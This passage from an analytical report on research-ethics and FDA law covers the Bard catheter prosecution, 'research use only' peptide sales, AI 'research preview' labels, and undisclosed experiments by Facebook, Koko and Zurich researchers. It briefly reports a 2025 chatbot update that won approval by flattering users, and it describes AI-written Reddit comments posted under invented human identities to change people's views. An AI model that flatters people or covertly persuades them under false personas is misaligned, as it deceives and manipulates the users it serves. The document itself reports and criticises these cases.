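Wolf said he would have rejected the plea if the government had not also been prosecuting individuals. It had indicted six people and, according to Pharma Intelligence's *In Brief*, dropped the charges against one, a former supervisor in regulatory affairs. In August 1995, after a 27-day trial, a jury acquitted Bard's former chief executive, George Maloney, and a former regulatory director, Kenneth Thurston. It convicted Leichter, Cvinar and David Prigmore, the Bard vice president above Cvinar, of conspiring to defraud the FDA. Each was sentenced to 18 months in prison, which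 a prosecutor quoted in Clinica's *Former Bard executives get 18 months* called a clear message to corporate officers. The trial judge let them stay free while they appealed.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "safety" in the rule that requires a supplement for any change affecting it. At trial, the prosecutors had used the dictionary definition, freedom from danger or risk, under which a change affects safety even if it matters only when a doctor ignores the label. The defence cited the regulation the FDA uses to decide whether to approve a device, which weighs probable benefits against probable risks for the device's "intended uses and conditions of use". The executives argued that the label limited the intended conditions to one turn, so what happened on the second turn was irrelevant.

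The trial judge did not choose between these definitions. He gave the jurors copies of the regulations, let each side argue for its own reading, and instructed them only on conspiracy to defraud and good faith.

Stahl held that this was an error. In a fraud case that depends on an unclear legal duty, the court must judge the defendants by the interpretation most favourable to them, if it is objectively reasonable. This gives people fair warning of what the law makes a crime. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an interpretation is reasonable. The defence's interpretation met this standard, partly because the government's FDA experts had conceded under cross-examination that a manufacturer might reasonably look to the approval regulation. The instruction on good faith did not correct the error, because jurors who misunderstood what the law required could easily have misjudged whether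 the executives had tried to obey it.

Stahl accepted only part of what the executives wanted. In his view, a company could not be charged with criminal fraud for failing to file a supplement over a use it knew about but sincerely warned against. But a use that the company promotes counts as intended whatever is on the label, so evidence that the executives knew of the sales talk about ten or 15 turns could have hurt them badly at a second trial. He added in a footnote that there might be sound policy reasons for requiring a supplement in both situations, but that a fraud prosecution was not the place to impose the requirement.

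LSU Law's *Clinical Trial Issues Result in Criminal Prosecution* calls the executives' defence not very credible, because the main competitive problem the redesign addressed was the need to turn the catheter further. That argument is persuasive about the company but weaker against the individuals, since little evidence tied them to the promotion and Leichter had insisted that sales staff follow the label when he learned that some did not.

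Stahl did not decide whether the testing was meant to assess safety. He called the government's evidence of a safety purpose strong, but the executives had offered testimony that they were checking preferences, or checking problems that arose only in unintended use. An appeals court could not decide whom to believe, so he vacated the convictions in March 2001 and sent the case back. He also said there was substantial evidence of guilt and refused to dismiss the charge.

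The three men then pleaded guilty, as Clinica's *Former Bard executives sentenced for FDA evasion* reported, so no second jury considered whether disaster checking was preference testing. The Gray Sheet's *Bard Decision Unlikely To Deter DoJ From Seeking Criminal Prosecution* (2001) described the Justice Department as disappointed with the outcome but determined to keep prosecuting device executives.

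The choice of charge mattered because conspiracy to defraud requires intent, so a reasonable misreading of the rules was a defence. The misdemeanours in the Norian case did not require intent. In a later case that reached the same appeals court, a jury found that two former executives of the device maker Acclarent had not intended to defraud or mislead anyone. It still convicted them of misdemeanours because, as FDLI's *U.S. v. Facteau* explains, their company had not given the FDA the required notice for the use it intended. The court upheld the verdicts in December 2023, according to *United States v. Facteau* (2023) by WLF, a group that had opposed the convictions.

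### Applying the exception to a chatbot

Suppose a firm has a chatbot with ten million users and sends an updated version to 100,000 of them. It asks them to rate the replies with a thumbs up or down and compares their ratings with everyone else's. The device rules do not cover an ordinary chatbot, but the exception's two conditions can still be applied to it.

The purpose condition depends on what the firm is trying to learn. If it shortens the model's replies to find out whether people prefer them, it is testing a preference. But a firm that retrains the model to stop giving wrong drug doses and then watches the ratings on medical questions is testing safety, and it loses the exception even if the update improves the model. USCI was in that position with Probe C.

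Many tests would fall in between. People often give a thumbs up because the answer solved their problem, and a general assistant is meant to solve problems, so the ratings measure effectiveness as well as taste. The firm could reply that effectiveness in device law means clinically significant results, which these ratings cannot show. The Bard executives raised a similar argument about informal feedback, but too late.

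On its own, the purpose condition would also favor careless firms. A firm that counts reports of self-harm during the test, and has decided how many would make it withdraw the update, is plainly testing safety. A firm that looks only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can say it never meant to test safety. The risk condition removes this advantage because it depends on what the update does to people, not on what the firm hoped to learn.

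Ratings would be a poor guide to whether an update causes more serious harm. If the old version led to serious harm for one user in 100,000 during the test, and the update made such harm 25 times as frequent, the same ratio as the wire breaks, about 25 people in a test group of 100,000 would be seriously harmed instead of one. If every user left one rating, and all 25 left a thumbs down, the share of bad ratings would rise by roughly 0.025 of a percentage point. A small gain in general popularity would hide that rise. The harmed users might not even complain, since an update can win approval by flattering people, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in 2025.

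The regulation does not specify what "at risk" should be measured against, though the Bard executives compared Probe B with Probe A. If any risk disqualifies a test, no chatbot update could pass, because the new version will make some dangerous mistakes, as the old one does. If only added risk counts, the firm has to know that the new version is no riskier before trying it on anyone. Internal tests can supply some of that knowledge, though USCI said the same of its bench tests. It is probably sensible to judge the risk by what the update changes. Shortening recipes is unlikely to hurt anyone, but changing how the chatbot answers people in distress might.

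The FDA's rule for food is stricter, since neither the company's purpose nor its own opinion of the risk is enough to exempt a test. Under FindLaw's *§ 21.56.104 Exemptions from IRB requirement*, taste tests are exempt from review by an institutional review board (IRB) if the food is wholesome and free of additives, or if any added ingredient is at or below a level that the government has found safe.

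The firm might also point to its terms of use, as USCI pointed to the one-turn label. The terms tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. By Stahl's reasoning, that warning could help against a fraud charge if it were sincere. It would help much less if the firm's advertisements showed people asking the chatbot about their symptoms.

If the firm failed either condition, it might not have to apply to the FDA. But even under the lighter rules for studies without significant risk, it would need informed consent from each of the 100,000 users.

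## Products sold to the public as "for research use only"

Synthes and Bard tested products on patients while claiming to do something else. Other sellers offer products to the public while claiming they are for research. The clearest current example is the online trade in weight-loss injections labelled "for research use only", a phrase that comes from laboratory supply, where it has a legitimate purpose. The FDA's response to the label's misuse helps in judging what an AI firm gains by calling a release "research", as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT as a "research preview".

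### Labels for unfinished laboratory tests

In US law a blood test kit is a medical device. It is an in vitro diagnostic product, a category that covers the reagents, instruments and systems laboratories use to examine specimens from the human body. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 809.10* (2014) requires a finished kit to carry detailed labelling, including warnings and the words "For In Vitro Diagnostic Use". Paragraph (c) exempts kits still in development if they carry a prominent warning instead.

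The FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) explains that the warning label depends on the product's stage of development. While developers are still working out in the laboratory what a test kit should measure or how pure its reagents must be, the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Tools for other laboratory research, such as reagents for isolating a gene linked to a disease, can carry the same label. If the manufacturer later runs stored or fresh specimens through the kit and compares the results with those of an established test, the label reads "For Investigational Use Only. The performance characteristics of this product have not been established."

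Kits with either label are exempt from most device regulation, including the requirement for an investigational device exemption (IDE). The exemption is reasonable because the testing should pose little risk to patients. The testing must be non-invasive, and nobody may use the result for a diagnosis unless an established method confirms it. The FDA issued the guidance because some laboratories were using these products to diagnose patients anyway. The patients did not know that their treatment was based on an unproven test.

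### Conduct that contradicts the label

The label alone does not create the exemption. The FDA considers the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the labelling, which it infers from all the circumstances in which the product reaches buyers. The FDA's guidance is not binding law, but it applies the agency's existing regulation on intended use.

A manufacturer may explain how to mix and store a reagent labelled for research, and may repair an instrument. If it explains what a result means for a patient, or helps a clinical laboratory validate the test for use on patients, the FDA counts that as evidence of a diagnostic purpose. The FDA may draw the same conclusion if sales staff routinely call on laboratories that do no research. Some manufacturers ask customers to certify that they will respect the label, which the agency treats as one factor, but the manufacturer remains responsible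 for its own conduct. A wrongly labelled product with no other exemption or permission is misbranded and adulterated. Synthes's executives were convicted of shipping an adulterated device.

Manufacturers' responsibility for customers who ignore the label was more controversial. A 2011 draft of the guidance worried diagnostics firms because it seemed to require them to police the laboratories they sold to. In August 2013 a member of Congress introduced a bill to limit the FDA's power to stop such sales, according to RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA removed the disputed language that November. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article*, companies risk enforcement under the final version if they take direct steps to encourage clinical use, but merely knowing about such use is no longer listed as a ground.

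### Injections "not for human consumption"

Several of the new weight-loss drugs are peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They include semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Eli Lilly is developing another, retatrutide, which has no approval for any use. In June 2023 Lilly announced a trial of 338 overweight adults in which those on the highest dose lost an average of 24 percent of their body weight in 48 weeks. Within months, hundreds of merchants were offering the drug to Americans, according to Whoriskey (2026), in *The “Miracle Drug” and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Lilly itself could not promote retatrutide because it was still investigational, but these merchants were selling something under that name with a research label.

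On 10 December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several of these sellers. One letter, *Prime Vitality, Inc. dba Prime Peptides* (2024), concerns semaglutide and retatrutide that the company had labelled "research purposes only" and "not for human consumption or clinical use". The FDA contrasted those labels with customer testimonials on the company's Facebook and Instagram accounts. One customer had used semaglutide for a few months and called it "a game changer". The company thanked another for sharing a "positive experience" with retatrutide and described the drug as "Safe & Effective".

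Some sellers worded their claims more carefully. Xcel Research said its peptides would help "research test subjects" feel fuller for longer and keep their blood sugar stable. In *Xcel Research LLC* (2024), the FDA treated these statements as claims about a drug for people. That reading is sensible, since the seller was describing benefits a dieter would want and had only changed the term for the person receiving them.

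Mile High Compounds, in Colorado, kept its advice more separate from its product. It sold retatrutide as "GLP-3 RT", labelled "in vitro research and educational purposes only". But its website linked to a community forum with a "cheat sheet" that gave the drug's real name, listed its uses as weight loss and addiction recovery, and recommended starting at 1 to 2 milligrams a week and rising to 12. The FDA's *Mile High Compounds LLC* (2026) still cites the cheat sheet as evidence of intended use, along with similar dosing advice for semaglutide and tirzepatide.

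The FDA's *Royal Peptides LLC* (August 2026) relies on weaker quotations. Some could have come from a real laboratory supplier, such as the statement that semaglutide "may be examined in research involving metabolic signaling". Others are clearly meant for patients, such as "Once-weekly injection for convenience", which would be irrelevant to a researcher working with cells. The company also gave buyers the means to prepare an injection. The agency noted in a footnote that it sold bacteriostatic water, which users mix with the powder before injecting it, alongside a "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator".

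In *Gram Peptides* (2026), the FDA extended this reasoning to the company's bacteriostatic water, holding that it was also a drug because the company sold it beside peptides that need mixing before injection.

The FDA has kept sending such letters. In April 2026 it published seven to marketers of weight-loss drugs, after dozens for the same violations over the previous year (Al-Faruque, *FDA warning letters target marketers of unapproved weight loss drugs*, 2026). The August group went to five sellers, all of whom had disclaimed human use (Legal 500, *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides*, 2026). The FDA also applied the same reasoning in December 2025 to drugs sold for building muscle (FDA, *Pinnacle Professional Research dba Pinnacle Peptides*, 2025) and in June 2026 to a supposed prostate treatment (FDA, *Wholesale Peptide*, 2026).

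The letters apply the same rule as the 2013 guidance, that a label does not settle a product's intended use and a disclaimer fails when the seller's other conduct contradicts it. The FDA read the websites, social media accounts and forums, and looked at what else was for sale. It did not need to show that any customer had injected the product or been harmed. A warning letter is only the agency's accusation, which the company may dispute, and no court has ruled on these websites. The rule still allows honest use of the label, for example by a chemical supplier that sells to laboratories and gives instructions only for storage and handling.

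### Prosecutions and their limits

The letters alone have not stopped the trade. Whoriskey found that 11 of the 14 companies warned about retatrutide since December 2024 were still advertising it or other unapproved peptides in May 2026, and eight were still selling retatrutide. A month after one company got its letter, a woman associated with it assured customers in a video that it was "still in action". Sellers also use influencers as sales affiliates, and these influencers show their followers how to inject a product whose label forbids it. The FDA received ten reports of harm associated with retatrutide in 2025 and 26 in the first five months of 2026, eleven of which involved a hospital stay. The reports can't prove that the drug caused the harm, and more people were taking it, but nobody is running a study that could separate the drug's effects from those of impurities or wrong doses.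 Public Citizen wants tougher enforcement, though its report came out before the August letters and the longest of the recent prison sentences.

The FDA warned Paradigm Peptides in 2022, and the company replied that its products were not for human use. It kept selling them after a second warning two years later. Its owner, Matthew Kawa, pleaded guilty to illegal importing and to selling unapproved drugs with intent to defraud, and was sentenced to 70 months in prison and ordered to forfeit $5 million, according to 95.3 MNC's *Illinois man, Indiana woman sentenced in federal illegal drug sales case* (2026). The company had forged laboratory certificates, and testosterone in some of its products contributed to one customer's psychosis, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Peptide vendor sentenced to six years for “incredible trail of harm”* (2026).

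In another case, Brandon Piper was sentenced to 21 months for helping sell drugs from China through websites that called them research products, although he knew customers were taking them. Many of the drugs were also falsely labeled as coming from the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Gobles Man Sentenced for Selling Chinese Drugs Without FDA Approval* (2026). Both men lied about more than research, so their sentences are poor evidence of how a judge would punish a seller whose only deception was the research label.

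### What "research" means on an AI preview

On a reagent, "research" describes what the buyer will do with the product. The buyer is a scientist, the product is a tool or a prototype, and the label is meant to keep it away from patients. On a public AI preview, "research" describes what the firm is doing, which is learning from the public's use of the product. A medical device maker that sincerely used the word in this second sense would be admitting that it was running a trial, with all the duties that a trial brings.

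The peptide sellers were not doing research. Their customers were not scientists, and there is no sign that the sellers recorded what happened to the buyers. An AI firm that logs conversations and compares versions has a better claim to be doing research. "Research preview" is therefore a more honest label than "for research use only" on a vial of retatrutide, and the firm's users have a better claim than the peptide buyers to the protections that research subjects have.

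Other AI notices resemble the laboratory labels more closely. When Google added AI summaries to its American search results in 2024, it put the words "Generative AI is experimental" beneath them. Like the investigational label, this warns that the product's performance is uncertain. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told people not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, which restricts use much as "not for use in diagnostic procedures" does. The box that a new user ticks to accept such terms works like the certificates that some diagnostics firms collect from laboratories. By the FDA's reasoning, none of these notices would settle what the product is for. Google showed its summaries to ordinary people making everyday searches, so it is hard to see them as experimental in any sense that would limit who takes part.

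An AI firm whose terms forbid medical use could contradict them without any advertising, just by suggesting a question about symptoms on the chatbot's opening screen. If the firm's engineers helped a hospital test the chatbot for sorting patients by urgency, that would be the kind of technical support that counts against a diagnostics manufacturer.

The case is harder to judge when the firm does none of this but knows that many people ask about their health anyway. The change to the 2013 guidance favours the firm, because the FDA backed away from holding sellers responsible for merely knowing how their products are used. But a chatbot that answers a question about a dose supplies the same thing as the peptide sellers' calculators and cheat sheets, whereas a reagent comes with no interpretation of the result unless somebody writes one. The firm could reply that it built a general tool, and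 that a library also contains books on dosing. That reply is reasonable if nobody adapted the system to medical questions, but much less convincing if the firm trained it to answer them well and published its scores on medical examinations, because the FDA counts a product's design as evidence of its intended use.

The larger difference is the legal consequence of an inaccurate label. Federal law forbids marketing a new drug across state lines without an approved application, so showing that a peptide is meant for people also shows that the sale is illegal. No American statute forbids selling an unproven chatbot unless its purpose is medical, so if "research preview" turns out to be a poor description, the firm may still sell the chatbot as an ordinary commercial product.

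The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a firm that advertises its chatbot as reliable cannot count on small print to excuse it. But the Act governs the firm's claims and does not require a trial before sale. A peptide seller who took the research label off the vial would be openly selling an unapproved drug, whereas an AI firm can legally take the word "preview" off an unchanged system with no new evidence that it is safe.

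## Online experiments on people who did not know

Some online services study their users without telling them, and outside researchers have done the same. Three such cases caused public anger between 2014 and 2025: one at Facebook, one at a mental health non-profit called Koko, and one that University of Zurich researchers ran on the discussion site Reddit. Different rules applied to the company, the non-profit and the university, but none of the people studied gave the kind of consent that a medical trial requires.

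### Facebook's hidden posts

An algorithm chooses which posts appear in Facebook's News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts, because friends write more than anyone can read. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered that selection for 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student at the time of the study.

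Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one matching word from a standard list. For one group of users, each positive post from a friend had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being omitted each time they loaded their feed. A second group had negative posts omitted in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which had a similar share of posts omitted at random. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages, and private messages arrived as usual. Anyone who used Facebook in English was eligible.

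The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words, a rise of 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by 0.07 points and increased positive words by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. More noticeably, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words overall.

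These numbers are poor evidence that Facebook harmed anyone. But they are averages over roughly 155,000 people in each group, so they cannot show whether a few people reacted badly. The study also measured only what people posted. Facebook ran the experiment to find out how large the effects would be, so it did not know in advance that they would be tiny.

The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. That falls well short of what the Belmont commission meant by consent. A policy that people accept when they sign up can't describe the purpose and risks of an experiment the company hasn't designed yet, and people can't withdraw from a study they don't know about.

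### Cornell's reason for not reviewing it

The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, which had no federal research funding, but it did apply to Cornell. The university's institutional review board (IRB) decided that it did not need to review the study. In a statement that *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces, Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never the data, so he was not "directly engaged in human research". Cornell described its researchers' role as taking part in initial discussions, analyzing the results and working on the paper.

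The published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. People who design an experiment help decide what will happen to its participants, and a review board will miss this if it asks only who handled the data. Still, Cornell may have read the federal rules correctly. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. Experts who spoke to Relias Media's *Special Report* saw a grey area.

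Kramer and his co-authors told the journal that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The paper presents it as one of the tests Facebook uses to improve the News Feed, but also claims to provide the first experimental evidence that emotions spread on a massive scale through social networks. Because that claim is about people in general, the study would fit the Common Rule's definition of research if the rule applied to Facebook.

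The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published the paper, requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, published in July 2014, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it. But he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

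### The Maryland statute

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, argued that state law protected Facebook's users where federal rules did not. House Bill 917, a 2002 Maryland law, extends the Common Rule's requirements to research on people regardless of who funds it. In a letter to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, the professors accused Facebook of "blatant violation" of the law, MediaPost reported. They said the law requires researchers to describe an experiment to its subjects, disclose the risks and let people opt out.

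The letter also accused OkCupid, a dating site that had admitted to lying to users about how compatible they were with potential partners. OkCupid had removed users' photographs for a day as well, to see how their conversations would change, and its chief executive described the tests in a blog post titled "We Experiment on Human Beings!" Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*

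No enforcement case followed, and no court has decided whether the statute covers a company's experiments on its own users. A company could argue that the federal rules do not apply to private firms, so a state law requiring it to follow them adds no obligations. That reading would leave the statute with almost no purpose. Another weakness in the professors' argument is that the law covers only research. Facebook could hardly deny doing research after publishing a scientific paper, but a company that ran the same test and told nobody could. If the law had worked as the professors hoped, it might have restricted mainly the companies that publish their results.

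Eric Meslin, a bioethicist, told Relias Media that virtually every social platform was probably running experiments like Facebook's, and warned that criticising the company could "drive research underground".

### Koko's messages of support

Koko runs a service on which people in distress ask for help and other users reply. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had tried adding GPT-3, a text-generating model from OpenAI. Morris (2023), in *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, said the trial had covered about 30,000 messages. The model drafted replies and people supervised it, which he called a co-pilot approach. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those people had written alone, and response times fell by half.

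*Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that Morris also said the ratings dropped once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, and that Koko ended the experiment. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris replied that Koko had explained the AI's role when people joined, and that each message the AI helped write carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", Gizmodo reported. If users read that note on every message, it is unclear what they could have learned later, although a Twitter thread is an imprecise way to report an experiment. If the notes appeared as Morris said, Koko's users knew much more than Facebook's had.

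Critics asked whether Koko's users had known enough about the experiment. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, said that Koko had not properly disclosed the nature of the experiment to people who were seeking mental health support. Grohol (2023) argued in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* that anyone who tries such a tool on vulnerable people must follow the ethics of human research. A note saying that a bot helped write a message does not tell the reader that somebody is comparing that message with others to see which works better.

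Morris claimed that the consent rules did not apply, partly because participants had opted in and partly because they were anonymous. Neither reason is convincing, because opting into a support service is not agreeing to be in a study, and anonymity protects people's privacy but gives them no say in what happens to them. The rules probably did not apply anyway, though, if Koko, like Facebook, used no federal money.

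### A crisis tool tested on young people

A more troubling Koko study came to light that March. It had run in August and September 2022 on people aged 18 to 25 whose posts on Facebook Messenger, Discord, Tumblr or Telegram contained words suggesting that they might harm themselves. According to Malwarebytes' *“Just awful” experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023), which summarised reporting by the news site Motherboard, the participants did not know they were test subjects.

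Koko directed them to a chatbot, which asked what they were struggling with. If the answers suggested a crisis, the software randomly assigned the person to one of two responses. One gave a crisis hotline number. The other was a one-minute questionnaire about triggers, ways of coping and people to turn to, which turned the answers into a safety plan and included information on reaching a hotline. The questionnaire followed a fixed script and did not use a language model.

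The study had 374 participants. Ten minutes later, those who had filled in the questionnaire reported a greater fall in hopelessness than those who had received only the number, and they were more than twice as likely to say they had used the resources offered. That is mildly encouraging, but ten minutes is a very short time to judge a tool for people at risk of suicide. Morris said Koko had also looked at longer-term effects, which the study did not report.

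Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, was a co-author. Her university's IRB determined that the project was not human subjects research, because Koko had recruited the participants and collected the data, and Schleider's laboratory had only analysed records with the names removed. Cornell had reasoned in much the same way about Facebook. Under this reading of the rules, a university can help produce and publish a study of people while an organisation that no board oversees handles all the interaction with them.

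Participants consented by accepting Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which said that Koko could use their data for research. Morris defended this by saying that a fuller request for consent at that moment would have driven many people away from help. This is a real difficulty, since a long form can itself harm someone in a crisis. Federal rules partly allow for it by letting an IRB waive consent for some minimal-risk studies where asking would make the research impracticable. But a board would first have had to agree that the risk was minimal, a large assumption about suicidal people and an unproven tool, and it could have demanded better follow-up in return.

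### The University of Zurich on Reddit

Unlike Facebook's and Koko's experiments, the Zurich experiment was reviewed by an ethics committee before it began. It ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post opinions they accept may be flawed and others try to change their minds. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments.

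The researchers, who have remained anonymous, used AI to write comments and posted them from accounts that looked human. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that they started with 34 accounts. Reddit's systems silently hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, and the other 13 went on posting. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

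According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, measured by the marks posters give to comments that alter their view. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. No journal has reviewed the persuasion figures. It is also unclear how much they show about the strength of the AI's arguments, because a comment from an account pretending to be a rape survivor contains false testimony as well as reasons, and the testimony may have persuaded the reader.

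The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The moderators told the forum's users in late April 2025, after more than a month of exchanges described in a report in the AI Incident Database.

#### What the ethics committee did

The committee at Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in 2024 as one of four related studies. It warned that this one would be "exceptionally" challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did neither. The university explained that such assessments are recommendations without legal force, and that responsibility lies with the researchers.

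The researchers gave a different account of the review, maintaining that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. Both accounts may be partly true, since a committee can let a project go ahead while giving advice it cannot enforce. A committee with an American IRB's power over a device trial might still have waived consent in Zurich if it thought the risk was minimal. But it could have required the researchers to follow the forum's rules, and the moderators say they would have refused permission.

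According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university first responded to the moderators' complaint by giving the principal investigator a formal warning but defending the study. It said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and consult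 online communities before experiments on them.

#### Whether consent was impossible

The researchers justified the secrecy by saying that people who know they are in a persuasion study, and who are often paid to take part, do not behave as they do when a stranger tries to influence them online. They argued that someone who uses bots to manipulate a forum will not ask permission, so they could not ask either if the test was to be realistic. They added that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that receives 7,000.

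The first argument has some force. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that studies of high social value can justify deception. But the argument supports only withholding the details from individual participants. It does not justify bypassing the moderators, who already work with academics and keep a list of studies that the forum has joined. It also does not justify the false identities, which a study of AI-written arguments did not need.

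OpenAI had already tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of old discussions from the same forum. The moderators cited this as research that did not experiment on people without their consent. Such a test cannot show how a live exchange would go, so it would not have satisfied the Zurich team.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, describes taking part in a study as providing a service, so she thinks participants should learn of the risks "even if those risks are low". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, raised a harm that the university left out when it discussed trauma. She asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could work if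 they did not. Logan MacGregor, one of the forum's moderators, had joined it after leaving most other social media because discussion there was so hostile. He said that he felt violated, though he also thought that the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

### Meyer's defence of corporate experiments

Michelle Meyer, who had sided with Cornell over Facebook, thinks that much of the criticism of corporate experiments is confused. A company that runs a website has to choose a version of it, usually one that nobody has tested. If it gives version A to everyone, few people object. If it gives A to half its users and B to the other half to find out which is better, people call it an experiment on human beings. But users consented to neither arrangement, and the company could have given either version to everyone without drawing comment.

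Pearson, an education company, randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software. Two displayed encouraging messages as students worked, and the third did not. Critics condemned the test. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so if Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, it might have given all of them the worse version and never found out.

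Meyer (2019) said in a lecture on this work that health systems, businesses, schools and governments with captive audiences are often ethically obliged to run experiments.

#### Her evidence

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to find out whether people judge tests more harshly than untested policies. They recruited most participants online in the United States, and the last study used staff of a large health system. Each participant read a short, randomly assigned story in which somebody chose policy A, policy B or a randomised comparison of the two, then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). None of the stories mentioned consent.

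In the first study's scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of the standard precautions. Participants gave average ratings of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting them on posters, but only 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other. The researchers then tested seven scenarios outside hospital care, and the table gives the percentage of participants who called each decision inappropriate.

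| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Randomised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 |
| Poverty relief | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

Going by the average ratings, participants thought significantly worse of the test than of the policies in every scenario except basic income.

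In another scenario, a doctor prescribed one of two approved blood pressure drugs. Participants had no reason to think either drug was better, but they still disliked a test comparing the two more than simply prescribing one. The effect was about 30 percent smaller when the story was set in a walk-in clinic where patients already got whichever drug the available doctor prescribed. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

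The researchers also coded participants' explanations of their ratings in four studies. Among those who read about a test, 18 percent complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy. Another 24 percent objected to experimentation itself, some using phrases like "guinea pigs". Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy raised that objection.

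#### The dispute over the numbers

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose an experiment serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy while another 30 percent cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30 percent, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60 percent, even though none of them objects to experiments. A fair comparison would use each person's ratings of both the test and the policy that person likes less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings by pairing participants and using new data on how closely people's ratings of two policies agree. In the seven scenarios of the table, the difference vanished, with an average of 3.48 for the test and 3.44 for the less-liked policy.

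The table shows that this explanation is possible. In every row, objections to A and B add up to about as many as objections to the test, or more. That sum is an upper limit on how many people objected to at least one policy, since some will have disliked both and been counted twice. Objections to the test exceeded that limit in the hospital and drug scenarios, but the critics thought those stories unfair. For example, a director who knows of two life-saving reminders and gives each patient only one appears to be withholding something.

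Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all except self-driving cars, the test scored below the participant's less favoured policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the test while objecting to neither policy. But opinion was divided, with 44 percent ranking the test as the worst of the three options and 37 percent ranking it as the best.

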